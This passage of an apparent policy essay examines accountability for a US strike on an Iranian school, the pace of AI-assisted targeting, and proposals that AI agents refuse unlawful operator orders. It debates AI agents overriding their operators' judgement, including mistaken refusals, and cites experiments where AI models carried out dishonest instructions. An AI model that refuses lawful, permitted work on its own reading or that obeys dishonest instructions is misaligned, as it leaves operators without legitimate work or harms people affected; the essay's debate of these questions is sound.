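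The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That standard is less than proof, and the mission's report isn't legally binding. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Much depends on what the people who approved the strike believed. If they thought the building was military, investigators have to ask whether those people had done everything feasible to verify it.

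An inquiry should therefore establish who added the school to the target list, when somebody last checked the entry, what the approving officer saw on the screen, and how long that officer had to decide. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams presumably worked at once, and planners had probably studied some targets for months, so the average is weak evidence of how long this approval took. But the overall pace is a reason for the inquiry to include whoever set it.

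Whether commanders were responsible could depend on the warnings. If commanders knew that officers were recklessly approving strikes from old data and let it continue, command responsibility might apply. It would not apply if an analyst made an honest mistake and nobody committed a crime, though the United States could still be responsible for inadequate precautions. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, want legislators to ask defence officials how they use AI in targeting and what protects civilians.

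The Pentagon began an internal inquiry into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted to see the results. The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Some details may need to stay secret to protect intelligence sources, but that hardly explains why the public can't know whether anyone ignored a warning.

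### The operator nobody supervises

Some operators have no effective supervisor. One person may run a hundred AI agents from a laptop, and a head of government may control the officials who are supposed to investigate. In the past, even a dictator needed soldiers and clerks, some of whom refused orders. Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. An operator who replaces soldiers and clerks with obedient machines no longer faces such refusals. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, AI models usually carried out dishonest instructions that many human agents refused.

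In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when their operators order them to. They call agents that would break the law out of loyalty "AI henchmen", and they are especially worried about governments using them. The law could give an agent duties without making it a legal person, and its maker would have to build it to obey them.

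The main objection to refusal is that it moves judgement from the operator to the machine and its maker. Laws are often vague, and courts disagree about them, as two did in 2026 over the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic. A company that trains an agent to recognise illegal orders has to choose an interpretation of the law, and a government that depends on the agent would be bound by that choice without having agreed to it. A mistaken refusal during a military operation could also lead to deaths.

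Limiting refusals to clear cases would answer much of this objection. An agent could refuse to fire on surrendering soldiers, for example, but pass a doubtful order to a named official outside the operator's control. Courts or legislators could correct the maker's reading of the law. An operator who was sure the order was lawful could also ask a person to carry it out, although this would help little once machines had replaced most of the people who could do so.

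Obeying the law also requires accurate facts. If a database lists a school as a barracks, an order to attack it may look lawful to an agent or a human officer. But an agent could refuse to put any building on a strike list until someone had confirmed what it was used for and when this was last checked.
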